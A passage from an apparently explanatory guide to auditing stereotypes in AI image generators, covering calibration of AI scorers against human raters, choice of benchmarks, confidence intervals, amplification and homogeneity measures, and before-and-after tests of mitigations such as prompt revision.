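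The models in GRAS were small, but newer and larger ones have similar problems. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) tested 23 open models with questions whose answers weren't in the picture. One image showed a European man and a Black man, and the question was which of them had been trying to buy drugs. The correct answer was always "unknown". On average, the models gave that answer 29 percentage points less often when they saw the people in an image than when they read about them. When they did choose a person, they picked the stereotyped answer about three quarters of the time. They identified the groups with 90% to 95% accuracy, so poor recognition doesn't explain the result.

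Melange left out nationality because nationality often has no clear visual signs. Its results still suggest that an auditor should offer the model a "cannot tell" option and report how often the model gives this answer for each nationality.

Judging whether an image is stereotyped is a different task from answering questions about people. Dai and colleagues used two AI judges for this task, and their scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.76 and 0.78. These figures combine all types of bias, including gender and profession, which are easier to see, so they provide little evidence about nationality.

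Adding a second AI judge may not catch the first one's mistakes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared AI judges with people on whether images matched their prompts. Judges from two model families, and a larger model from one of them, accepted many mismatched images that another vision-language model had selected. People rejected more of these images. The study wasn't about stereotypes, but it shows that several AI judges can make the same mistakes.

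### Calibrating a scorer against people

An auditor can find out how far to trust a scorer by comparing it with human ratings of some of the images.

1. **Fix the scorer.** Choose the model version, the phrases and the question wordings in advance, and leave the nationality out of the text. Alsudais found that CLIP and similar models favoured traditional dress when the text named the country.
2. **Draw a random sample of images from each nationality.** Picking images with striking machine scores would distort the comparison. The sample should include every scene and generator in the audit.
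3. **Collect human ratings.** Use the same traits, and keep the panels from different countries separate. A scorer that matches German raters may also reproduce their stereotypes.
4. **Measure agreement for each nationality.** Calculate both the correlation within the nationality and the average difference between machine and human scores.
5. **Compare this with agreement among people.** When Girrbach and colleagues checked their labels for race and ethnicity, the software agreed with people almost as well (kappa 0.638) as people agreed with each other (0.654). A low figure for a scorer may therefore mean that the trait is hard to judge.

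Correlation alone can hide a serious bias. In this invented example, the auditor has converted the machine scores to the raters' 1-to-5 scale.

| Nationality in the prompt | Correlation within nationality | Human average, sample | Machine average, sample | Machine average, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Turkish | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The scorer ranks the images equally well within both nationalities, but it rates Turkish people 0.6 points too low. On the machine scores alone, the gap across all images is 0.7 points. The auditor can correct each average using the sample:

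corrected average = machine average for all images + (human average − machine average in the sample)

This gives 3.7 + (3.6 − 3.7) = 3.6 for Germans and 3.0 + (3.5 − 2.9) = 3.6 for Turks, so the gap disappears. The correction works for any scorer if the sample is random, but it improves precision only if the machine scores follow the human ratings closely within each nationality. Otherwise the sample's average human rating is at least as good by itself. The auditor also has to repeat the correction for each new generator, because the scorer's error may change with the style of the images.

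Real photographs provide a second check, and the DeZIM portraits are suitable because their human ratings differed little between groups. If a scorer rates the Arab or Turkish portraits much lower than the White ones, it is probably adding a stereotype that the human raters did not apply. A small gap is less conclusive, because the robes and headwear common in generated images may still affect the scores.

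A scorer that fails these checks may still be useful for counting smiles or headscarves, which people can verify quickly, but ratings of warmth and competence should then come from people.

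## Computing the result and checking it with a second instrument

Suppose raters give images of Germans an average of 4.2 for competence and images of Ethiopians 2.7. The gap shows only that the generator portrays the two groups differently. We would need one comparison to show that the images exaggerate what people already believe about the two groups, and another to show that they misrepresent the actual populations.

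### What to compare the images with

| Benchmark | What the auditor compares | Claim that a difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equal portrayal | Ratings of images of different nationalities | The generator portrays some nationalities more favourably than others |
| Reported stereotypes | Ratings of the images and survey ratings of the same nationalities | The images are more or less extreme than the beliefs people report |
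| Measured facts | The images and data about the population | The images misrepresent the population |

The same images can look very biased under one benchmark and hardly biased under another. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google Images results for thousands of social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", and had people label the gender of the faces. These were web images from 2020, not AI-generated ones. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), where 0 is an equal split, the images averaged 0.14, or 57% men. When 2,500 people reported which gender they associated with each category, their answers averaged only 0.025 lower than the images. For the 685 occupations with US labour statistics, the images averaged 0.15 and the workforce 0.08, a gap of 0.07.

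The same thing happens with generated images. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked 13 generators for images of people in 75 occupations.

| Occupations | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Not linked to either gender | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Typically female | 22.5% | 17.0% |

Images of typically female occupations are far from an equal split between men and women, but they don't differ significantly from the labour data. The share of men was 22.5% in the images and 17.0% in the workforce, so the images were slightly less skewed. The paper wrongly describes this difference of about 5.6 points as a shortage of men.

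An overall average can also hide a strong stereotype. Runway's image generator Gen-4 drew men in 46.7% of its images, which is not significantly different from half. But it drew men in 96% of the images for typically male jobs and 4% of those for typically female jobs, and it exaggerated the gender imbalances in US labour data more than any other generator tested.

No statistic can determine which benchmark is right. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compare images with US census data but don't recommend that generators match the data. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, and images of lawyers with the same share would be accurate but would also reproduce the effects of a history of exclusion.

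Measured facts exist for some things that images show, such as age and income, and OASIS uses them where available. No census measures how warm or competent a nation is, and the closest data come from personality questionnaires. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) compared 30 traits in 22 countries, using 130,602 online responses, and found mostly small differences. The review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* cites data from 62 countries showing that national averages varied about a third as much as individuals within a country.

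For traits such as friendliness, portraying countries equally is therefore also close to portraying them accurately. That isn't true of everything that influences competence ratings, because countries differ greatly in wealth and schooling. Poorer surroundings in the images of one country may be realistic.

### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests one generator with the prompts "a person", "a German person", "an Italian person", "a Turkish person" and "an Ethiopian person". The auditor places each prompt in four everyday scenes and generates ten images per scene, which makes 40 images per prompt and 200 in all.

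The raters are 36 people from each of Brazil, Germany and Turkey. They score every image over several sessions, without seeing the prompts. They use a scale from 1 to 5 for four warmth items and four competence items, all of which have passed the tests of measurement invariance. A separate sample in each country answers the same items about the nationalities themselves.

*War or Peace?*, a study of how people perceive relations between great powers, has already used a survey like this last one. Participants in the United States, China and Japan rated Americans, Chinese and Japanese on three warmth words and three competence words. The items for each dimension agreed well with each other, except when Japanese participants rated the warmth of Japanese people, where the reliability was 0.66.

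The table shows the invented averages for the Brazilian raters, whose own nationality is not one of the four. "Difference" is the image rating minus the rating for "a person".

| Prompt | Competence: survey | Competence: images | Difference | Warmth: survey | Warmth: images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | – | 3.8 | – | – | 3.5 | – |
| German | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
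| Italian | 3.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | +0.3 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Ethiopian | 3.0 | 2.7 | −1.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The Turkish images score 0.4 points lower on perceived competence than the neutral ones, but only 0.1 points lower than the average of the four nationalities (3.5). The neutral images score above that average, perhaps because the generator draws "a person" as someone from a rich country. The 1.5-point gap between the German and Ethiopian images is the same whichever reference the auditor chooses.

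### Intervals for images and raters

Another 40 images from the same prompt would give a slightly different average, and so would another 36 raters, so an interval that allows only for the choice of raters is too narrow. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, illustrate the problem with made-up data in which ten young and ten old people rate the attractiveness of ten faces. Averaged over the faces, the young raters give significantly higher scores (p = 0.029), but most of the difference comes from a single face, which the young rate 4.8 and the old 1.8. When the analysis treats the faces as a sample too, the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.144).

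For the difference between two prompts in the invented audit, a simple approximation adds up the error from each source:

standard error² = variance of images / 40 + variance of images / 40 + variance of raters' gaps / 36

A rater's gap is the difference between their average scores for the two sets of 40 images. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for image averages within a prompt and 0.6 for raters' gaps. The squared standard error is then 0.25/40 + 0.25/40 + 0.36/36 = 0.0225, where the first two terms cover the two sets of images and the third covers the 36 raters. The standard error is 0.15, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.29 points either side of the difference. It would extend 0.20 points if we treated only the raters as a sample.

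The approximation slightly overstates the error because it counts inconsistency in individual answers twice, once in each part. A mixed-effects model, which Brysbaert and Debeer teach, avoids this and can also account for differences between scenes.

Recruiting more raters narrows the margin only up to a point. With 1,000 raters, it would still be 0.22 points, because each prompt would have only 40 images. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same argument about brain imaging, where many researchers compare two sets of five pictures even though they would never compare two groups of five people.

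### Changing the rater country

The next table gives two differences from the neutral prompt for all three panels, with 95% intervals. It assumes the same standard deviations in every country.

| Images and trait | Brazilian raters | German raters | Turkish raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian, competence | −1.1 (−1.39 to −0.81) | −0.9 (−1.19 to −0.61) | −1.0 (−1.29 to −0.71) |
| Turkish, warmth | −0.2 (−0.49 to 0.09) | −0.5 (−0.79 to −0.21) | +0.1 (−0.19 to 0.39) |

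Raters from all three countries judge the people in the Ethiopian images much less competent than those in the neutral images. Only the German raters' scores support the conclusion that the generator makes Turks look cold.

To show that two panels disagree, the auditor has to test the difference between them directly, because one interval can exclude zero and the other include it even when the panels don't disagree. Here the difference between the German and Turkish raters is 0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.6 points. Both panels scored the same images, so if they react to individual images in much the same way, the error from the choice of images largely cancels. The error from raters remains, and it gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.36/36 + 0.36/36) = 0.28. The difference is larger than this margin, so the panels in this example do disagree.

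The difference between the two panels could come from either panel's attitudes to Turks or from how each panel reads the same facial expressions. Using real photographs or randomly assigned names could help the auditor find out.

Simulating the panels with a language model would be cheaper but could produce disagreement where there is none. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' simulated survey answers with real people's. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For two Claude models and the larger Llama model, country also predicted simulated answers to World Values Survey questions too strongly in nearly all of the 32 cases tested. Simulated Germans and Turks might therefore differ far more than real ones. The study covered only text, so nobody knows whether the same would happen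 with image ratings.

### Computing amplification

To find out whether the images exaggerate the stereotypes that Brazilians report, the auditor can calculate how much the image ratings rise when the survey ratings rise by one point. This is the slope of a regression line:

slope = sum of (survey deviation × image deviation) / sum of (survey deviation²)

A deviation is a nationality's score minus the average of the four nationalities. Average competence is 3.5 in both the survey and the images, so the deviations are 0.5, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.5 for the survey and 0.7, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.8 for the images.

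slope = (0.35 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.40) / (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.25) = 0.78 / 0.52 = 1.5

A difference of one point in the survey corresponds to a difference of 1.5 points in the images, so the images exaggerate the competence stereotype by half. For warmth, the ratio is 0.22 / 0.52 = 0.42. Italians still look warmer than Germans, but by less than in the survey. If almost everyone in the images smiles, that could be the reason.

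Allowing for the same two sources of error as before, the interval for the competence slope is about 1.2 to 1.8, and the interval for the warmth slope is about 0.1 to 0.7. Both apply only to these four nationalities, and the result depends heavily on the two extreme ones. The competence slope falls to 1.32 without the Ethiopians and rises to 1.68 without the Germans. A general claim about how the generator treats nationalities would require data on many more.

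The slope is also based on answers to two different questions. Survey respondents rate Ethiopians in general, while image raters judge 40 particular people whose faces and clothes they can see. People may spread their scores more widely for one question than for the other, so a slope of 1 doesn't prove that the images match the stereotype. To check for this, the auditor can have the same panel rate photographs of real people from the four countries. If the photographs gave a slope of 0.3, the generator's 1.5 would be striking, but if they gave 1.4, most of the apparent exaggeration would come from the way people rate pictures.

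Noise in the survey is a further problem, because it flattens the slope:

observed slope = reliability of the survey averages × true slope

*Reflection on modern methods* derives this formula for medical research, where a single blood pressure reading is a noisy measure of a patient's usual level. Suppose images match a stereotype exactly, with a true slope of 1, but the survey averages have a reliability of 0.7. The auditor will find a slope of 0.7 and wrongly conclude that the images soften the stereotype.

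If the reliability in the invented audit were 0.8, the true competence slope would be 1.5 / 0.8 = 1.88, so noise can't explain the exaggeration. The true warmth slope would be 0.42 / 0.8 = 0.53, still well below 1. Noise in the image ratings widens the interval but doesn't flatten the slope.

The reliability in this formula is how consistently a new sample of respondents would reproduce the differences between nationalities. The figures in *War or Peace?* instead measure how well the items agree with each other. Correcting the slope requires repeated measurements. Berglund (2012) warns in *Regression dilution bias* that the correction isn't appropriate in every situation, so an auditor should also report the uncorrected slope.

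Amplification means something different when the benchmark is the generator's training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the gender of people in Stable Diffusion's images of occupations with the gender of people in its training images. The paper uses the training images whose captions are most like the prompts, and recommends against using every image whose caption names the occupation, because captions and prompts often differ in other ways. A generator could reproduce its training data accurately and still exaggerate what Brazilians believe, so any amplification figure has to be reported with its benchmark.

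### Sameness within a group

Forty images that average 2.7 for competence might show a mixture of people or nearly the same person 40 times. The average could be the same in both cases, although the second is arguably more stereotyped.

Mucher and colleagues measure sameness with what they call the homogeneity gap:

homogeneity gap = average similarity within the group − average similarity to images of other groups

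If pairs of images of Ethiopians had an average similarity of 0.70, and pairs showing an Ethiopian and someone else averaged 0.55, the gap would be 0.15. A large gap means that members of the group look more like each other than like everyone else.

The study tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell with 50 occupations, 50 places in the United States and 50 surnames, making 100 images per prompt. The prompts did not include a race. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the people in the images into racial groups. CLIP measured the similarity of whole images, and a face recognition model measured the similarity of faces.

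In all three generators, the images classified as Black resembled each other more than those of any other group. In Flux Schnell, the homogeneity gap for these faces was 0.110. The generator may draw Black people with less variety, but a face recognition model that distinguishes Black faces less finely would give the same result. Measuring the gap in photographs of real people would help separate these two explanations. Every prompt asked for an ID photo with a neutral expression and a clean background, which leaves out much of what makes national stereotypes visible.

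Mucher and colleagues also compared the racial mix of the images with census data, using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares

If the images for a prompt are 90% White and 10% Black and the benchmark is 70% and 30%, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so 20% of the images would have to show a Black person instead of a White person to match the benchmark. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, with an average distance of 0.452, compared with 0.312 for Imagen and 0.310 for Flux. One reason is that its images showed more Asian people, which would bring it closer to a global benchmark.

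Stable Diffusion also produced the widest range of skin tones, yet its images were the most similar to each other overall. A generator can also depict the right groups with little variety. For the surname Kim, all three generators came within 0.1 of the census, but Imagen's images had a homogeneity gap of 0.237, among its highest. An audit therefore needs to report how similar the images are separately from the racial mix and the average ratings.

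These results concern US racial groups, not nationalities, and those for Hispanic people are unreliable because agreement on that label among Gemini and two human raters was only 0.463. An audit that names the nationality in the prompt doesn't need to classify the people in the images and can use the homogeneity gap directly.

### Would another instrument agree?

Suppose the invented audit also tested a second generator and found a competence slope of 1.1. That slope alone may not show that the second generator is less biased, because different bias tests can rank the same models differently. The evidence for this comes from text rather than images. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of gender bias in occupations on the same ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.

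Eight of the tests detected bias. In the other two, the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. But the eight tests did not agree on which models were more biased. Kendall's W was 0.07, where 1 means all rankings are identical and random rankings would average 0.12.

The direction of the bias even differed between tests. Models tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote freely about a person or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, but most favoured the woman when they had to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. In a version of the choice test about social class, they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions.

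The rankings may disagree because the tests measure different things, or because each test is too noisy to separate ten similar models. Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to create larger differences. The reliability of one test rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but the rankings still didn't agree, even among the six added models alone. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the reliability of two other tests rose only to 0.22 and 0.13. They also rebuilt all ten tests themselves, and the study had enough models to rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

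To rank models this similar with a reliability of 0.8, the test with an initial reliability of 0.39 would need an estimated 248 items instead of 40. Another test would need about 1,000 instead of 32.

Small changes within one test can also affect the results. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight language models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. In 17.1% of cases, a model's answer changed with the wording. Some of that variation was random, since models changed 6.3% of their answers when asked the identical question three times, compared with 10.5% when asked three different wordings. Across four task formats, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking.

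Gan and colleagues also tested how best to distribute 200 answers per model across 360 templates. Using one template for all 200 gave an average error of 10.63 percentage points, measured against the full set. Spreading them at random over the templates reduced the error to 1.86 points. For images, this supports using many scenes and wordings with a few images each.

### What a validated scale can settle

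The instruments in these two studies came mostly from AI research. Psychological scales might be sounder because they have been refined through decades of work on people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested that idea by giving 17 language models three established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values.

The questionnaires passed some checks. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people did, although many changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (correlation 0.47), as theory predicts.

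Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more bias in these tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but praised female candidates for being warm and generous. One likely explanation is that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't.

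This failure need not occur in an image audit where people fill in the scale, because the generator never sees the items. It could occur if a vision-language model replaces the raters, because direct questions about a person's honesty or ability may trigger the same training. In either case, a scale can be reliable and correlate with other scales as expected, yet fail to predict what matters in a new use. Evidence that the SCM items work for people judging named groups doesn't show that they work for people judging generated pictures of those groups.

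A second instrument can supply some of the missing evidence. In the invented audit, new viewers could see pairs of images, one German and one Ethiopian, and choose which person should repair their computer. If they chose the Ethiopians less often, and within each nationality chose people with low competence scores less often, the scale would have predicted a decision.

If they chose both equally often, the result would be harder to interpret, because the competence scores might not affect decisions, or viewers might have noticed the comparison and tried to be fair. Showing each viewer only one person and asking how likely they would be to hire that person would make the comparison less obvious. Until an auditor has evidence of this kind, the safest claim is that these raters judged the people in the Ethiopian images to be less competent, reported with the size of the gap and its interval.

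## Testing what a mitigation changes

A developer who wants a generator to stereotype less can retrain it, adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, or have a language model rewrite the prompt first. To measure the effect of such a mitigation, an auditor can run an audit before and after it with the same prompts, raters and instrument. Any difference in the ratings should then come from the mitigation or from chance.

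### The before-and-after test

Raters should score the images from before and after the mitigation together, in random order and without knowing which set an image belongs to. If they scored the new images months after the old ones, they might have become stricter in between, or guessed that the new ones were supposed to be better. If the generator lets the user fix the random seed, using the same seeds in both sets gives pairs of images that start from the same noise, which makes the comparison more precise.

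The auditor needs four separate results, because a mitigation can improve one and worsen another.

| Result | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Who appears when the prompt names no group? | Share of each group in images of "a doctor" |
| Portrayal | How does a group look when it appears? | Ratings of warmth and competence, and similarity within the group |
| Fidelity | Does the image still show what the user asked for? | Share of images that raters say match the original prompt |
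| Accuracy | Does the image fit the known facts? | Comparison with statistics or historical records, where they exist |

In the invented audit, images of Germans averaged 4.2 for competence and images of Ethiopians 2.7, a gap of 1.5 points. Suppose the averages after a mitigation are 4.3 and 3.4. The gap is now 0.9 points, so it has shrunk by 0.6. This change depends on four sets of images instead of two, which makes it less certain than either gap:

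standard error² = 4 × (variance of images / 40) + variance of raters' changes / 36

A rater's change is how much the gap shrinks in that person's ratings. With standard deviations of 0.5 for images and 0.6 for raters' changes, the squared standard error is 4 × 0.25/40 + 0.36/36 = 0.035. The 95% interval extends 0.37 points either side of the estimated 0.6-point reduction, from 0.23 to 0.97, so the improvement is probably real. A reduction of 0.3 points would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

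The auditor should also generate new "before" images instead of reusing the ones that caused the complaint. Those images may have been unusually bad by chance, as with some of the scenes Dai and colleagues selected, and a second set would then look better even without any mitigation.

### Changing who appears

A mitigation can change representation without changing portrayal. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, built a separate solution for each. They first asked Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) for 10,000 images of "a person", and their classifier labelled 47% of the people White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian.

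Their first solution, SDXL-Inc, consists of 12 retrained versions of the generator, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders, and picks one at random for each image. All six groups then appeared about equally often, and so did men and women. However, the images used for retraining came from SDXL itself. If SDXL gives almost every Middle Eastern man a beard, the version for Middle Eastern men has probably learned to do the same. SDXL-Inc would then produce more Middle Eastern men but still give almost all of them beards.

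The second solution, SDXL-Div, was trained on Flickr photographs of real people. AlDahoul and colleagues compared each generated face with the others in its group. The average similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latinx faces. The faces became more varied, but the study didn't test whether they looked friendlier or more capable. It also used broad racial groups, not nationalities.

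Changing who appears in an image can also make it inaccurate. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of German soldiers from the Second World War (Baum and Villasenor, 2024, *Rendering misrepresentation*). Google acknowledged that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive" and temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people. An audit that measured only representation would have counted these images as an improvement. Audits therefore need both prompts that specify a place or period, such as a street in Reykjavik or a historical army, and prompts that leave them open.

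Baum and Villasenor also tested how DALL-E 3 added diversity that spring. The language model that rewrote their prompts included "a diverse group" when they requested "a group of rich people", but didn't mention diversity when they requested "rich people". Even with the longer phrase, slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some diversity. All 20 images of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man, although none of the rewritten prompts specified age, gender or ethnicity. These tests were small and used a version that is now old, but they show that a mitigation can work for one wording and fail for a very similar one.

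### When prompt revision adds the stereotype

Prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt, can add stereotypes as well as diversity. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studies this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Website users usually can't see the revised prompt, but the researchers could obtain it through the developer interface.

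The study used 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room". Each prompt had one English version that named no place and 31 translated versions that did, each for a different combination of language and place, such as Italian for Italy. This made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

The revision step can add national stereotypes to some prompts and diversity to others. DALL-E 3's language model added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt for an Australian opposition politician, and the pyramids to one for a person doing sports in Egypt. For "a family", with no place named, it described an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children.

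To measure how strongly revision marks a place as different, the researchers compared the meanings of two revised prompts:

markedness = 1 − similarity between the revised prompt with the place and the revised prompt without it

A score of 0 means that naming the place made no difference. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a Finnish living room may well differ from an American one. The comparison may also favour English-speaking countries, because the version without a place was always in English.

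The second measure, flattening, is the average of the share of added words that are distinctive for the place and the share of prompts that receive at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the added words are distinctive and 90% of the prompts receive at least one of the top ten, the score is (0.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.55.

Switzerland and Finland had some of the highest scores because words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in revised prompts on almost any subject. Mexico's distinctive words included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus", and Saudi Arabia's included "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe). A flattened portrayal is not necessarily unfavourable. A chalet in the snow might make the people in front of it look richer or friendlier, but Urman and colleagues did not collect ratings of warmth or competence.

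### Separating revision from the image generator

A stereotyped prompt revision doesn't prove that the revision caused the stereotype in the image, because the generator might have drawn the same thing from the original prompt. To test this, the researchers used two generators that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. They gave each one the original prompts and the versions revised by GPT-Image's language model, keeping all other settings the same. Each generator's own biases were therefore present in both sets of images.

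A vision-language model described every image, and the researchers calculated markedness from the descriptions. They limited the main test to four countries with prompts in English, so that a change of language couldn't affect the images. The table shows the median scores.

| Country | Flux-2-Dev: original | Flux-2-Dev: revised | SDXL Lightning: original | SDXL Lightning: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
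| United States | 0.529 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.647 |
| United Kingdom | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.647 | 0.708 |
| Australia | 0.583 | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| India | 0.692 | 0.743 | 0.775 | 0.780 |

Revising the prompts increased markedness in every case, and only the increase for India in SDXL Lightning was not statistically significant. Many of the additions were stereotypes. In Flux-2-Dev, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in the descriptions of 11.7% of the UK images from original prompts and 39.8% of those from revised prompts. "Desert" rose from 0% to 14.3% for Australia. This is good evidence that revision causes some of the stereotyping.

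The table also shows that revision narrowed the gap between India and the United States, from 0.163 to 0.116 in Flux-2-Dev and from 0.174 to 0.133 in SDXL Lightning. Urman and colleagues don't discuss this result. It may be partly because the generators already drew bindis and dhotis for India without revision, which left less for revision to add. Auditors who reported only the gap would conclude that revision had made the images fairer, although it had made the images of both countries more marked. A before-and-after test should therefore report the score for each nationality as well as the gap.

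Flattening in the images also rose, from an average of 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux-2-Dev. Some individual scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers may have added the shares for this test instead of averaging them, which would not affect the direction of the change.

The test covers one revising model and four countries. A smaller test for Switzerland separated the effect of revision from that of translation. Revision added words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue" to the image descriptions, while the words that set the translated prompts apart, such as "billboard" and "stovetop", were mostly unrelated to Swiss culture. Revision is also only part of the explanation, because in the three commercial systems an average of only 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in the image descriptions were already distinctive in the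 revised prompts.

Auditors can copy this design to test a change to the revision step. They would collect revised prompts from before and after the change and give both sets to the same generator. This works only if the developer discloses the revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had to leave out xAI's system because the company stopped disclosing them around March 2026.

### Changing the hidden instructions

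The language model that processes a prompt also follows a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. A simple mitigation is to add an instruction to be fair. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested this and several alternatives on two generators, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. Its bias score measures how far the people in the images depart from an equal split by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, from 0 (equal) to 1 (as unequal as possible). The table shows the results for prompts that named only an occupation, such as "a botanist".

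| Version | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewritten user prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made the score slightly worse in both generators. FairPro, the researchers' own method, worked better. It has the language model identify the stereotypes a prompt is likely to trigger and write new instructions for that prompt. In Qwen-Image, the images matched the prompts as well as before (a CLIP similarity of 0.277), but in SANA 1.5 the similarity fell from 0.275 to 0.262. The best result, 0.746, is still far from an equal split.

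These scores concern representation, but none covers nationality. A generator could improve on them and still show every Ethiopian doctor in a run-down clinic. One finding suggests a further risk for nationality prompts: when a prompt specified one characteristic, the images became more uniform in others. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Similarly, in the OASIS results for doctors, naming a nationality increased the share of men in one generator. After a mitigation, an auditor should therefore check the age and gender of the people shown for each nationality as well as their clothes.

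### Supplying the stereotype to avoid

FairPro relies on the language model to infer the relevant stereotype. Dai and colleagues tested how much it helps to supply the correct stereotype. Their benchmark, IMPLICIT-Bench, has 1,831 sets of three prompts. One set consists of "a mover helping with relocation" and two versions of the same scene, one with "a man mover" and one with "a woman mover".

Asking for the opposite of a stereotype often fails to avoid it. In scenes where all three neutral images from Qwen-Image showed the stereotype, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 54% for requests for the opposite. The generator still drew the stereotype in 31% of the images whose prompts asked for the opposite.

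The researchers then tried two mitigations on the neutral prompts. In the first, a language model rewrote the prompt. In the second, called steering, they shifted the numbers that represent the prompt away from a text describing the stereotype and towards one describing its opposite. They scored the results with a formula that combines fidelity with bias, which an AI judge rated from 0 to 5:

score = 100 × average of [match × (1 − bias / 5)]

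The match is 1 if the image still shows what the neutral prompt describes and 0 if it doesn't. A matching image with a bias rating of 2 scores 100 × (1 − 2/5) = 60. An image that doesn't match scores 0, even if it contains no stereotype.

| Mitigation | Average bias | Images that match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting, no stereotype supplied | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
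| Rewriting, stereotype found by search | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Rewriting, correct stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |
| Steering with two newly written scenes | 1.01 | 23.2% | 14.8 |

Both steering rows use the correct stereotype. The last method reduced bias the most and would rank first on that measure alone, but fewer than a quarter of its images still showed what the prompt asked for.

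Rewriting helped much more with the correct stereotype than without it. The search for the most similar entry in the researchers' own database found the correct one for only 40% of prompts. When they removed the correct entry, no method improved on the original score. For an army commander, the relevant contrast was between intimidating and kind, but the search returned smart versus scruffy clothes. A developer could take national stereotypes from a list such as SeeGULL, but the mitigation would probably miss any stereotype that isn't on the list.

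These gains also depend on which model rates the bias. Qwen3-VL had both rewritten the prompts and scored the images, so the researchers had a second model, InternVL3, rate the bias in images from 297 of the sets. Bias still fell with all four methods they checked, but none significantly improved the combined score. For rewriting with the correct stereotype, the combined score rose 6.1 points with Qwen3-VL's ratings and fell 1.9 points with InternVL3's, on the same images.

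The second judge may be wrong. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.76 for the first judge. It also rated the original images' bias at only 1.65 on average, which left less room for improvement. Blind human ratings of the images before and after the mitigation would be better evidence than either judge's ratings.

Another weakness of the score is that an image showing the opposite stereotype receives the maximum. A generator that drew every mover as a woman would score very well. Similarly, a mitigation that replaced every Mexican's sombrero with a business suit would remove one stereotype without making the images more varied. Only 35 of the 1,831 sets concern nationality, so the gains may not be the same size for national stereotypes.

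### Neutral wording and refined prompts

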